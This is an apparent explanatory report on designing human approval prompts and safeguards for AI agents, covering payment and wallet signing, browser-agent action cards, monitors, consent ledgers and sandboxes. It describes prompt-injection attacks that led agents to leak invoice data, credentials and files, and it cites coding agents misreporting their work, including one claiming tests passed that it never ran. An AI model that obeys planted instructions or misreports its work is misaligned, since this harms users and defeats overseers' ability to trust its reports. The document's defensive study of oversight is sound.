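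The record must also cover everything that affects what the action does. If the record for the email to Priya included only the spreadsheet's file path, the agent could edit the spreadsheet after the user approved the email, and the record would still match. If the record also included a digest of the file's contents, the edit would cause a mismatch. The same applies to a command that runs a script, since the script's code can change while its name stays the same.

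### Payment rules that cover the amount and the payee

European banks already have to bind many online payments in this way. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, requires a payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to produce an authentication code specific to both. Under this requirement, called dynamic linking, the code becomes invalid if either changes. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

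With dynamic linking, a customer who approves "€240 to Harbour Print" in a banking app approves only that payment. But dynamic linking can't protect a customer whom a fraudster has persuaded to pay, because the screen shows the correct amount and payee.

Sometimes nobody knows the final amount in advance, such as when a hotel blocks money on a guest's card. The regulation then ties the code to the amount the customer agreed to have blocked.

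The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organizations, extends this approach to purchases by AI agents. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. In the version published at the announcement, if the shopper is present, the merchant signs a cart mandate listing the exact items and price, and the shopper then reviews and signs it on their own device. Any later change to the cart invalidates the signatures.

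A shopper who won't be present for a purchase signs an intent mandate in advance, setting conditions such as the kind of product, a price limit and an expiry date. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

An intent mandate gives the agent much more freedom than a cart mandate. With permission to spend up to €200 on two concert tickets, an agent could buy seats behind a pillar without breaking any condition. The mandate works like a standing rule, so when signing it, the shopper has to foresee what could go wrong. The signature is useful evidence in a dispute about what the shopper authorized, but it doesn't prove the shopper read the conditions carefully.

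### Clear Signing: who explains the transaction?

An Ethereum wallet can easily display an amount and a payee, but it can't explain a call to a smart contract without a description of what that contract's numbers mean. Clear Signing, which the hardware wallet maker Ledger introduced in 2023, is an open standard for supplying that description. Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing* that a working group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, had launched a wider version on 12 May 2026. According to Ledger's *Clear Signing overview*, the company handed stewardship of the project to the Foundation on the same day.

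The explanations follow the ERC-7730 file format, which Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) proposed and which is still formally a draft. Anyone can write an explanation, known as a descriptor, but Castillo and colleagues expect a service's own developers to be best placed to do it. A descriptor identifies the contracts it covers by blockchain and address, names the project behind them, and gives a label and display format for each function's inputs. Developers can add one to an existing service without changing its contract.

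Sourcify, a project that verifies contracts' source code, explains the descriptor for USDT, a dollar-linked currency, in its *Introduction to ERC-7730*. A request to transfer one USDT contains the number 1000000 and a long address. The descriptor identifies the number as an amount of USDT, which has six decimal places, and the address as the recipient. The wallet can then display "Send", "Amount 1 USDT" and, if it has a trusted source for the recipient's name, "To vitalik.eth".

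Developers then publish the descriptor by submitting it to a public registry hosted by the Ethereum Foundation on GitHub. According to the tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, automated checks compare the descriptor with the contract's verified interface. Developers must also supply at least one sample transaction for each function, along with the text a wallet should display for it, and the checks report any differences. The registry's maintainers look for malformed or potentially malicious entries, but inclusion does not mean that anyone has audited or endorsed the descriptor.

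Before the handover, Ledger's security team reviewed each submission for hidden information and misleading terms, as Trail of Bits described in 2025. Now independent auditors can publish a signed attestation that a descriptor accurately represents its contract. *ERC-8176* proposed these attestations because wallets had no way to verify who had reviewed a descriptor. In Sourcify's example, a wallet uses a descriptor only if Ledger or the security firm Cyfrin has attested to it. Cyfrin has published a first round of attestations.

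Wallet developers choose which registry and which auditors to trust. The Clear Signing initiative's *Governance* page explicitly avoids prescribing one trust policy for every wallet. This prevents a single organization from deciding what everyone sees, but it also means two wallets could show the same request differently, one in plain language and the other as raw data.

Before a user signs, the wallet looks for a descriptor that matches the contract's address and blockchain, then uses it to translate the request. An attacker who controls the user's computer could alter a translation made there, such as the output of Qin and Duan's decoder. According to Trezor's *Clear Signing* page, the company's hardware wallets instead decode requests in their own firmware, the software built into the device, and the code is public so outsiders can inspect it.

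### Adoption and gaps in coverage

More than 40 services were taking part at launch, according to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless. Sourcify now lists live implementations by Ledger, Trezor and the software wallet Ambire, plus two software libraries for other wallet developers. Trezor supports four of its models and is adding services in phases, starting with well-known ones such as Aave, Lido and 1inch. These counts don't show what share of signing requests people now see in plain language, which would be a better measure of progress.

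If a contract has no descriptor, Trezor displays its usual blind-signing warning. Ledger devices also fall back to blind signing when they find no match for a structured message. Even when a service has a descriptor, Ledger devices display requests from another company's wallet in plain language only if that company has an agreement with Ledger.

Nested requests leave another gap. If the wallet has no descriptor for the inner call, the standard allows it to show only a hash, so the outer request may look clear while its most important part stays hidden.

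Sourcify suggests that the standard could handle "maybe 99% of cases", but this figure is a hope that isn't based on measurement. The format is deliberately simple because hardware wallets have limited capabilities and shouldn't have to run complicated programs supplied by outsiders. Some contracts will be too complicated for it to describe.

### An accurate request with an uncertain result

Even a faithful descriptor explains only the request. The result can still depend on the contract, which in USDT's case allows pauses and fees. The explanation could also become wrong if the contract's owner replaces the code in a way that changes what a function does and nobody updates the descriptor.

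Contracts can limit some of this uncertainty. A currency's price may move between signing and execution, so a request to swap currencies can include a minimum amount to receive. With a descriptor, the wallet might display "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH", where WETH is a tradable form of ether. The user doesn't know exactly how much will arrive, but the contract should cancel the swap if it would return less than 0.42 WETH.

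Another option is simulation, in which software runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and reports the predicted changes. Ledger argues that simulation can lose context. For example, a legitimate transfer to another blockchain can look like a total loss if the software simulates only the blockchain the money leaves. Ledger sells the competing approach, but the example shows why a list of balance changes may need an explanation too.

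### When the description itself is false

Descriptors move some of the user's trust from the website to whoever writes and checks the explanation. Castillo and colleagues warn that attackers will try to add misleading descriptors to registries. They also point out that a descriptor written in good faith can draw on deceptive data. Someone could give a worthless currency the name of a well-known one, and a wallet that relied on the name would display it. They require wallets to warn users about information they can't verify, and recommend showing full addresses beside any names.

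Auditors can revoke an attestation, but the standard's developers have debated whether that is enough. In the discussion of *EIP-7730*, one participant argued that a wallet could simply withhold the plain-language display when there is no valid attestation. Another wanted a separate category for descriptors removed as malicious. Without one, users would see the same generic warning for an unreviewed new service and a known fraud.

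*Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* proposes that users sign a transaction's description together with its data. The contract would generate a description from the data and reject the transaction if it differed from the description the user signed. A compromised website could still display a false description, but the contract would reject the resulting transaction.

This proposal would make the contract enforce the description, without a separate registry. It would also add computation to every transaction, require an exact standard wording, and often require a second signature. One participant in the discussion worried that a fraudulent contract could come with a reassuring description. Another replied that the proposal was meant only to stop attackers from misusing contracts that people already had reason to trust.

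Many people will continue to rely on the web page, so it needs protection too. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing a Trillion Dollar Security grant for WEBCAT* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether a website's code matches what its developers signed. An early Firefox version blocks the page if the code doesn't match. The August grant funds a version that can be built into wallets. WEBCAT works only for participating websites, and it can't help if the developers sign bad code or an attacker obtains their signing keys.

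### The Verifiable Action Card for browser agents

An agent that has misunderstood its task or been manipulated can write a description that misleads the approver, so the approval prompt should take its facts from the pending action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) credits a researcher named Weng with the term "consent integrity", which means that an approval reflects the true action and not the agent's account of it. Weng's design for coding agents builds the prompt from the operation the agent asks the operating system to perform, such as writing a file. According to Irshad and colleagues, the design assumes a trusted display without implementing one, and asks for approval too often.

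Their own design is for browser agents. It has five components:

1. Provenance marking labels text by its origin, so that the system can distinguish the user's instructions from the content of a web page.
2. An action descriptor records what the browser is about to do, including the destination website, recipient, amount and any file to upload. A program reads these details from the form that the browser will submit and ignores the wording on the button.
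3. The card displays those details in the browser's own interface, outside the web page, with "Deny" as the default answer.
4. A risk gate identifies actions such as sending or paying and flags those that the user doesn't seem to have requested. It looks for an outside recipient or an amount missing from the user's instructions, or for any such action when the user asked only for information.
5. Execution binding compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the action if they differ.

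If a page's "Save draft" button would really transfer €5,000, the card shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount. This works even if the page has deceived the language model. But the design assumes that the user's computer, the browser and the program that carries out actions are trustworthy. A hardware wallet needs fewer assumptions, because its screen is separate from the computer.

The risk gate would catch some mistakes in the email to Priya and could miss others. It should flag an address at another company if the user had mentioned neither the address nor its domain (the part after the @). A different Priya at the user's own company might not count as an outside recipient, in which case the card would show her address without a warning. The card could show the spreadsheet's path without revealing the hidden page of salaries. Because the final comparison covers only the recipient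 and amount (elsewhere the paper adds the type of action and its destination), it would not detect a changed attachment.

### What the 24-scenario test measured

Irshad and colleagues built 24 test scenarios on local web pages, with 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They compared the card with no confirmation at all and with an ordinary prompt based on the page's button label. They also tested the card without provenance marking. Pooling the trials with five models gave these results:

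| Type of confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without provenance marking | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

Without confirmation, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The paper's introduction gives the range as 80% to 100%, but its results table and abstract support the 68% figure, which comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 100% figure comes from a model with only seven trials in total. Only two models were tested on the full set of scenarios, and attacks succeeded 68% of the time on one and 83% on the other. In a separate run with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 80% of the time without confirmation and 0% with the card.

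The paper counts only 248 of the 576 trials expected from running 24 scenarios three times under four conditions with each of the two main models. It excluded trials that ended in errors and trials in which the agent did not act or did not reach a clear outcome. If some conditions lost more trials than others, the exclusions could have affected the comparison.

The test used a simulated confirmer instead of people. With the card, it refused every action the gate flagged and approved the rest. The 0% therefore shows that the gate flagged the attacks that reached it or that the final comparison stopped them. A program that blocked every flagged action would have achieved the same result without a display.

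For the ordinary prompt, the simulated confirmer refused only if the label contained an alarming word, such as "delete" or "transfer", that was absent from the user's request. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between 72% and 0% to the accuracy of the information shown. But the card also came with a risk warning that the confirmer always obeyed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the true details from that of the warning.

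No legitimate task was blocked in the test, but its harmless scenarios suited the gate's rules because they either had no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. Someone who tells an agent to "pay this month's electricity bill" hasn't given an amount, so the gate would flag the payment. The simulated confirmer would then refuse it, though a real user could look at the card and approve it.

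The card also required approval almost as often as the ordinary prompt did, at 0.94 times per legitimate task. Routine approvals are easier because they take a single tap when everything matches the user's request, but frequent taps could get users into the habit of approving without reading.

The strongest result concerns binding, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. An attack that changed the recipient after approval succeeded with the ordinary prompt, but the card's final comparison detected the change and stopped the payment. This was only one scenario, and Irshad and colleagues leave testing such changes systematically to future work.

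For the other attacks, much would depend on the user. Agents reached the harmful step in 76% of the attack trials with the card. If people refused only 13.6% of those actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 66% of all attacks would still succeed (0.76 × 0.864), apart from any that the final comparison stopped. People might do much better with a clear card and a prominent warning, but the simulation can't show whether they would, because its confirmer always heeds the warning.

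The screen showed Anthropic's testers the dangerous command itself. An accurate display is necessary because people can't knowingly refuse an action that the screen hides, but they still have to read the display and recognize that something is wrong.

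## What information helps a reviewer judge an action?

A reviewer can read an accurate prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action, because the harm may depend on something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

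Suppose a user allows an agent to share only totals with an auditor, but the agent builds a file from raw rows and asks to email it. The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A trusted display would show these details accurately, and binding would ensure that the approved file went to the approved address, but the auditor would still receive data that the user wanted to keep private. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know what the user allowed and how the agent built the file.

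Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, by contrast, is evident from the proposed action itself, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient.

### Harm spread across several steps

An agent can exceed a cumulative limit even without an attacker. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had limited how much it could share in total. An agent running the Qwen3-30B model exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. Checking each action against the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. Checking the running total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the size of the problem depends on the agent.

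Some violations don't show up even in the full history of a task. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers a 10 o'clock slot. In a second run, the only difference is that the meeting is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Either offer is fine by itself, so a reviewer can only tell that the confidential reason affected the answer by comparing the two runs.

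One kind of leak occurs when two runs with the same permitted information disclose different things. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time can't detect this kind of leak without also raising false alarms, because the leak shows only when the runs are compared. The researchers also tested nine language models as reviewers. When the models saw one step at a time, eight never blocked the leak and the ninth blocked it in 3 of 30 trials. When they saw both runs together, eight recognized it every time and the other recognized it in 17 of 30 trials.

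A person answering a prompt about one action has the same limitation, however much history the prompt includes. Giving the assistant only the free and busy times would be safer, because it then couldn't use the reasons.

### An independent record of the agent's steps

For the invoice, the history of a single run is enough, but someone has to supply it. The agent's own account is a poor source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Any readable report has to leave out a lot, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But some reports also made claims the logs didn't support. In one, the agent stated that all tests had passed when it had never run them.

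The reports were least faithful when the agent had abandoned its plan, often resembling the plan more closely than the work. They tended to match what the agent had done when it followed its plan. The reports summarized finished coding tasks, but an approval prompt that relied on the agent to describe its earlier steps could easily have the same faults.

The evidence a reviewer needs is often already in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed agent runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

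Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that draws on such a log. A separate recorder captures the tool calls the agent actually makes, and a monitor tracks where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor applies this rule:

sources of the new file ⊇ sources of input 1 ∪ sources of input 2 ∪ … ∪ sources of input k

A new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to produce it. If the agent read three files but copied from only one, the monitor still lists all three, because a false connection is less dangerous than a missing one.

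Before the agent sends the invoice file, the approval screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the decision buttons, the reviewer can read a short statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor, and can open the recorded events that support it. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

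### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They assigned 20 people to each of four screens, and each person approved or refused 12 requests, for 960 decisions. Half the requests were harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and included up to 12 steps of earlier activity.

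| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instruction and a chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

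Giving people more information between the first screen and the third cut harmful approvals by 22.5 percentage points, almost three-quarters of the total drop. The third screen added the user's instruction and the log together, so their separate effects are unknown.

The ledger and the chronological log contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organizing those facts better. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for task type, task length and request order, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore have prevented many harmful approvals, made no difference, or caused a few more.

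The results by type of violation give another reason for caution. The ledger is mainly meant to connect earlier steps to the pending action, so it should help most with cumulative violations. But harmful approvals fell by about nine percentage points for cumulative violations (from 29 of 80 to 22 of 80) and by almost as much for local ones (from 10 of 40 to 7 of 40), where the reviewer didn't need the history. Perhaps the clearer layout helped with both, or the 20 people who used the ledger happened to be slightly more careful.

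The ledger also had no apparent benefit where it seems most needed, when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

When participants saw the ledger, which gave more information than the short description, the catch rate rose from 45.0% to 75.8%, but the wrongful refusal rate also rose from 8.3% to 14.2%. The median decision took about twice as long, and the average workload rating rose from 27.3 to 43.0 on a 100-point scale. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the chronological log, although the workload was nearly the same.

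These drawbacks would matter more in everyday use, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and reviewers behave as they did in the study. With the ledger, they would refuse about 8 harmful requests and 140 harmless ones. With the short description, they would refuse 4 or 5 harmful requests and about 82 harmless ones. Because of the low-prevalence effect, real reviewers would probably refuse fewer of both. The study can't show whether the ledger would keep its advantage when harm is rare, and Hossain and colleagues recommend varying the share of harmful requests in future experiments.

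### How reliable is the statement on the screen?

Every statement the volunteers saw was correct. In real use, the monitor would have to produce these statements itself, and it can miss harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues tested it without human reviewers on 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions. It detected 107 of the harmful ones (89.2%), missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence to judge the other six. It also raised five false alarms. It detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, which the volunteers also found harder, compared with 95.0% of local ones.

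They then removed parts of the monitor to see which ones mattered:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 of 80 |
| Without tracking where files came from | 48 of 80 |
| Without the user's original limits | 30 of 80 |
| Without a memory of earlier steps | 16 of 80 |

Removing the user's limits also raised false alarms from 5 to 15 out of 120. Without those limits, the monitor could identify sensitive-looking actions but not which ones this user had forbidden. A person reading a generic warning has much the same difficulty.

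The monitor needs a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of it, detection of cumulative violations fell to 51 of 80. Detection fell to 60 of 80 against attacks adapted to the monitor. The test used scripted variations on only 24 attack designs, so real attackers could find weaknesses it didn't cover.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions by itself, including those it lacked the evidence to judge. The number of attacked runs in which an agent carried out harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for a second. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both agents used small models with about eight billion parameters, so the starting rates are weak evidence of how current products behave.

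The monitor's catch rate was 89.2%, compared with 75.8% for people using the ledger, though the two tests used different sets of cases. This raises the question of why a person should review cases the monitor can already decide. Hossain and colleagues propose sending people the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence and stating on the screen what evidence is missing. They haven't tested how well people judge those cases.

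### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

Results for clearer displays were less encouraging in three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examined how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, a list of its actions, summaries and screenshots. In most of these tests, people judged finished answers to questions, not requests for approval.

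In the first study, participants used the agent for everyday tasks with its ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order when the cart contained two, and the participant believed the log. Participants also found the record long and repetitive, especially when they returned to a task after doing something else.

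The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written explanation linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the specification. The specification took the longest to review. Each display came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap.

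Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and compared the right products without showing that it misread a price. But participants disliked being unable to see the process, and some found the specification hard to follow because it separated the requirements from the steps.

For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the ordinary one. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. The standardized difference was medium-sized (Hedges' g = −0.65), but with so few participants, the 95% interval includes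 zero.

Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came from accepting two correct answers they had rejected with the ordinary one. When they missed a mistake, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the ordinary one (g = 0.85).

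Green check marks may explain some of this confidence. The researchers prepared the new display by hand but based it on the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw that requirement marked as met.

The ledger avoided two of these problems because its statements came from recorded events and it didn't display a verdict. Confidence matched accuracy slightly better among its users than among people using the chronological log. But the ledger's users never saw a wrong statement, so none could have misled them.

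A clearer display can improve accuracy when the task is to look something up. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. Participants answered 38% faster with a new display than with an existing one that showed the same kinds of information, and they got 93% of the questions right, up from 80%. One participant's score of 50% on the existing display accounts for part of that gap. The study didn't ask people to judge whether an action was acceptable.

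### What an approval prompt should contain

The research points to five elements of an informative prompt, with very different amounts of evidence behind them:

| Element | Example for the invoice file | Evidence from human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original limits | "Summary totals only" | Tested together with a chronological log |
| Exact details of the action | The file, the auditor's full address and the tool | Tested as a separate addition |
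| Combined consequence | The auditor would receive a file built from raw invoice rows | Tested as part of the ledger, with an uncertain benefit |
| Reversibility | The user can't recall the file once the agent sends it | Proposed only |
| Checkable evidence | Links to the steps that selected and copied the rows | Tested as part of the ledger, not separately |

Exact details have the most direct support, since adding them cut harmful approvals from 55.0% to 43.3%. Hossain and colleagues don't give an interval for this difference, but with only 20 people in each group, it is probably about as uncertain as the difference between the ledger and the log.

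The approval prompt should quote the user's limits because the reviewer may have written them hours earlier, or someone else may have written them. The reviewer also needs the limits to judge whether the action's consequence is acceptable. Sending raw invoice rows to an auditor could violate one user's limits but be exactly what another user wanted.

A description of an action's consequence has to be specific to help a reviewer. Yan had one group of participants set rules for plain-language categories such as spending money and sending or publishing information. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in that group. A label such as "sends information" would fit both the permitted invoice summary and the forbidden raw data, so it couldn't help a reviewer tell them apart.

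Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. Their interviewees already considered this. One, for example, was wary of letting an agent delete files and relied on backups and Git, which stores earlier versions of code. The researchers also suggest stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse, but they didn't test whether showing reversibility changes people's decisions. A label such as "can be undone" could also backfire if it encouraged people to approve without reading, or if the backup didn't work.

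Software can show a reviewer the actual changes to files before making them permanent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. A routine-looking command can run first, and the user then sees which files it added, changed or deleted. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area for the user to reject. This approach can't take back a disclosed password or a sent email, so YoloFS asks the user before letting an agent read sensitive files.

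Putting everything on the main screen would give reviewers too much to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A prompt can meet both needs by showing the limits, the exact action and its consequence first, with the recorded steps one click away.

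Those links protect reviewers only if reviewers open them when the summary is wrong. Hossain and colleagues propose testing this by showing reviewers false or incomplete statements and measuring how many they catch. Qin and Duan's wallet decoder needs the same test.

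## When should an agent ask for approval?

The cost-benefit test for checking an agent's work also applies to approval prompts. As a simple illustration, an agent should ask when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance of harm, L the loss, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of asking.

Suppose each review takes 30 seconds from someone who earns $60 an hour, so that c is $0.50. Early in a session, Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of roughly 17%, and at that rate the expected harm (p × L) must exceed about $2.94 to justify a prompt. After 50 or more prompts, their catch rate was roughly 5%, which raises the threshold to $10. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying $5,000 of work has an expected harm of $5, so a prompt would be worthwhile early in the session but not late.

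An action is no less dangerous when reviewers are less likely to catch a problem. If they catch too few problems to justify asking for approval, the agent needs another safeguard, such as a backup or a rule that blocks the action. Even when approval is worth asking for, it may not be enough. If the expected harm is $1,000 and reviewers catch 5% of problems, a review that costs $0.50 prevents $50 of harm on average but leaves $950.

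Refusing harmless actions has a cost too. Including it gives

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × w × R

where w is the wrongful refusal rate and R is the cost of each wrongful refusal. If reviewers refuse 3% of harmless actions and each refusal costs $10 in lost work, this adds about $0.30 per request. The expected harm must then exceed about $4.71 at the higher catch rate and $16 at the lower one.

### How extra prompts can weaken the others

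These formulas treat each prompt separately. But if people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, an extra prompt also lowers the catch rate for the others.

Suppose an agent takes 20 risky actions in a day, each with an expected harm of $20. A reviewer who sees only these and catches 17% prevents $68 of the $400 in expected harm. Suppose the agent first asks about 50 routine actions, each with an expected harm of ten cents. Reviewing them prevents less than $1 of harm and costs $25 in time. If the extra reviewing also tires the reviewer enough to lower the catch rate to 5%, reviewing the risky actions prevents only $20 of harm.

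In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a threshold number of requests. Each request beyond that lowered the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a threshold of 25 requests, the safest policy requested approval for 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when asking about every action. With a threshold of 50, the safest policy requested approval for 72% of the actions and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when asking about every action.

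Turan built fatigue into the model, so the simulation shows what follows from that assumption, not how people behave. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. If a reviewer catches few dangerous commands to begin with, fatigue can't reduce that number by much.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by burying a malicious request among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a policy that required approval for roughly 88% of routine actions let the malicious request through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that required approval for roughly 26% always stopped it when fewer than about 100 harmless requests came before it.

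The chance and size of a loss are also hard to estimate. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one judged only 45 safe. A company that sets a threshold for asking for approval is partly choosing how much risk to accept.

### Limiting the damage with a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, so fewer actions justify a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, and one with free file access could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. The operating system applies the limits to every program a command starts, and the agent asks the user only when it needs access beyond them.

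In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can read files and change those in the project folder, but by default they can't use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, though Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured this.

The user no longer reviews what the agent does within the sandbox's limits, and the agent can still delete the project's files there. Data can also leave through a permitted connection. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function. A security researcher found that a malicious file could make the agent upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now blocks requests to its servers that don't carry the session's own credentials.

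Limits on an agent's access can work where an approval prompt would probably fail. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. An approval prompt would have gone to the same employee who had just supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the leak.

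A sandbox that asks users to approve exceptions still relies on their judgment. Because many Cowork users can't read commands, Anthropic first ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, where no component could grant an exception. It later moved the agent's main program outside to make Cowork more reliable, but the code the agent runs stays inside. One drawback is that a company's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, and administrators can retrieve activity logs only afterward.

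Sandboxes can also create approval prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that a poorly fitting sandbox contributed to 41 of the 290 reports of file misuse they studied. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and the agent then offered to rerun the command without protection. After enough of these offers, some users turned the sandbox off.

### Undo and drafts

An agent can also ask less often if its actions are easy to reverse. YoloFS, the file system from Zhong and colleagues, holds changes for review at the end of a task, so it prompts the user during the task only when the agent tries to open something outside the project folder.

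On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, 1.3 for GitHub Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Claude Code completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS, about the same as without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 prompts by using a sandbox, but it often had to run a command twice, once inside the sandbox and again outside it.

YoloFS asks about files and folders instead of commands, so one answer covers every command that touches the same location. Codex sometimes wrapped a simple edit in a command of up to 330 characters. Saving the user's approval of that exact command was useless because the agent would never write it again. Saving approval of the command's general form would allow far too much.

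These tests counted prompts but did not measure whether users made good decisions. An automated program played the user and always allowed the action, and most tasks needed only one or two steps. With YoloFS, the user sees the final changes but not each command that produced them. After a long session, the list of changes could be so long that the user approves it as quickly as they would a stream of prompts.

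Drafts work similarly for messages. The agent could write the email to Priya, attach the budget and save it as a draft without asking, because the user can still change or delete it. The user would then review one finished message before sending it. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel. A countdown interrupts people less than a prompt, but the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, so an inattentive user lets every action through.

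### Sorting actions by risk

Many developers divide actions into tiers by risk and ask for approval only for the riskier ones. Guidance from Amazon Web Services, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends letting agents read data without asking and requiring one person's approval for low-risk changes. It recommends stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody answers in time, the system should normally block the action. Microsoft has also argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

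Neither document reports a measured reduction in approval prompts. The reduction would depend on how many of an agent's actions are assigned to the lower tiers, and safety would depend on whether those actions belong there.

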